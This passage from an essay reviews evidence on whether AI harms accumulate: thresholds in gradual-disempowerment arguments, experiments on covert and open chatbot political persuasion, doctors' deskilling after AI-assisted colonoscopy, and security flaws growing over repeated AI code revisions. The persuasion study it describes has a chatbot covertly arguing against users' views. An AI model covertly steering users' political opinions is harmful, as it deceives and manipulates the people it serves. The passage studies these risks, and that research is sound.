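We can't tell from any of these replies where the point of no return lies. Kasirzadeh leaves the question of how to evaluate critical thresholds to other work, and Kulveit and colleagues list it among the open problems. This doesn't refute either argument, since a threshold can exist before anyone finds it. But without knowing where it is, we can't tell how close we are or set a limit that rival companies could agree to observe.

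### What researchers have measured

The effects of political persuasion by chatbots might accumulate, because a chatbot can talk to the same person for months. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for more varied chatbots, argues that small nudges, such as a selective choice of facts, can compound into significant influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a similar claim on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

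Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. Even if the covert effect kept growing at the same rate, it would take more than a year and a half to match the open conversation's effect in standard deviations. Covert persuasion is probably weaker because it can only happen when the user raises the topic. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with open persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracy, since chatbots can't force people into such conversations.

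The effects of open persuasion also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems moved opinions by 12.9 points immediately after a conversation, but only 1.9 points remained when researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. An effect on charitable donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. If a person had an equally effective conversation each time the previous effect had faded this far, the total shift would level off at about 15 points, because each conversation would mostly replace what had faded since the last one. More frequent conversations might produce a larger total shift.

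*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. This suggests that some effects last long enough that they could accumulate, but not that they do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence that AI persuasion is having an effect in the real world. Covert persuasion would be hard to spot outside experiments, so the eight-week experiment is stronger evidence.

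These results are evidence against one part of Kasirzadeh's scenario, the idea that each successful manipulation leaves people more vulnerable to the next. They have little bearing on the rest of the scenario or on gradual disempowerment, which depends on people becoming less necessary rather than on anyone changing their minds.

Studies of human skill are closer to that argument. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centers introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterward. The study was not randomized, so something else may explain part of the drop. It compared only two periods, so it can't show whether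 the loss keeps growing.

Software provides a clearer case of accumulation. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had a language model revise the same programs repeatedly. After five rounds, the number of critical security flaws had risen by 37.6 percent. The researchers recommend that people check the code between rounds. Jedlička expects this kind of correction, but competition discourages it.

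Of the AI harms discussed here, only the software flaws have been shown to build up over repeated steps, and only in a laboratory. The doctors' loss of skill has been measured, and it might compound if hospitals came to rely on AI because their staff had grown worse at working without it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human influence over the economy, culture and politics reinforce each other, but this has not yet been demonstrated. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major business decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. To test their central claim, researchers would need to check whether people who lose influence in one of the three areas then lose it faster in the others.
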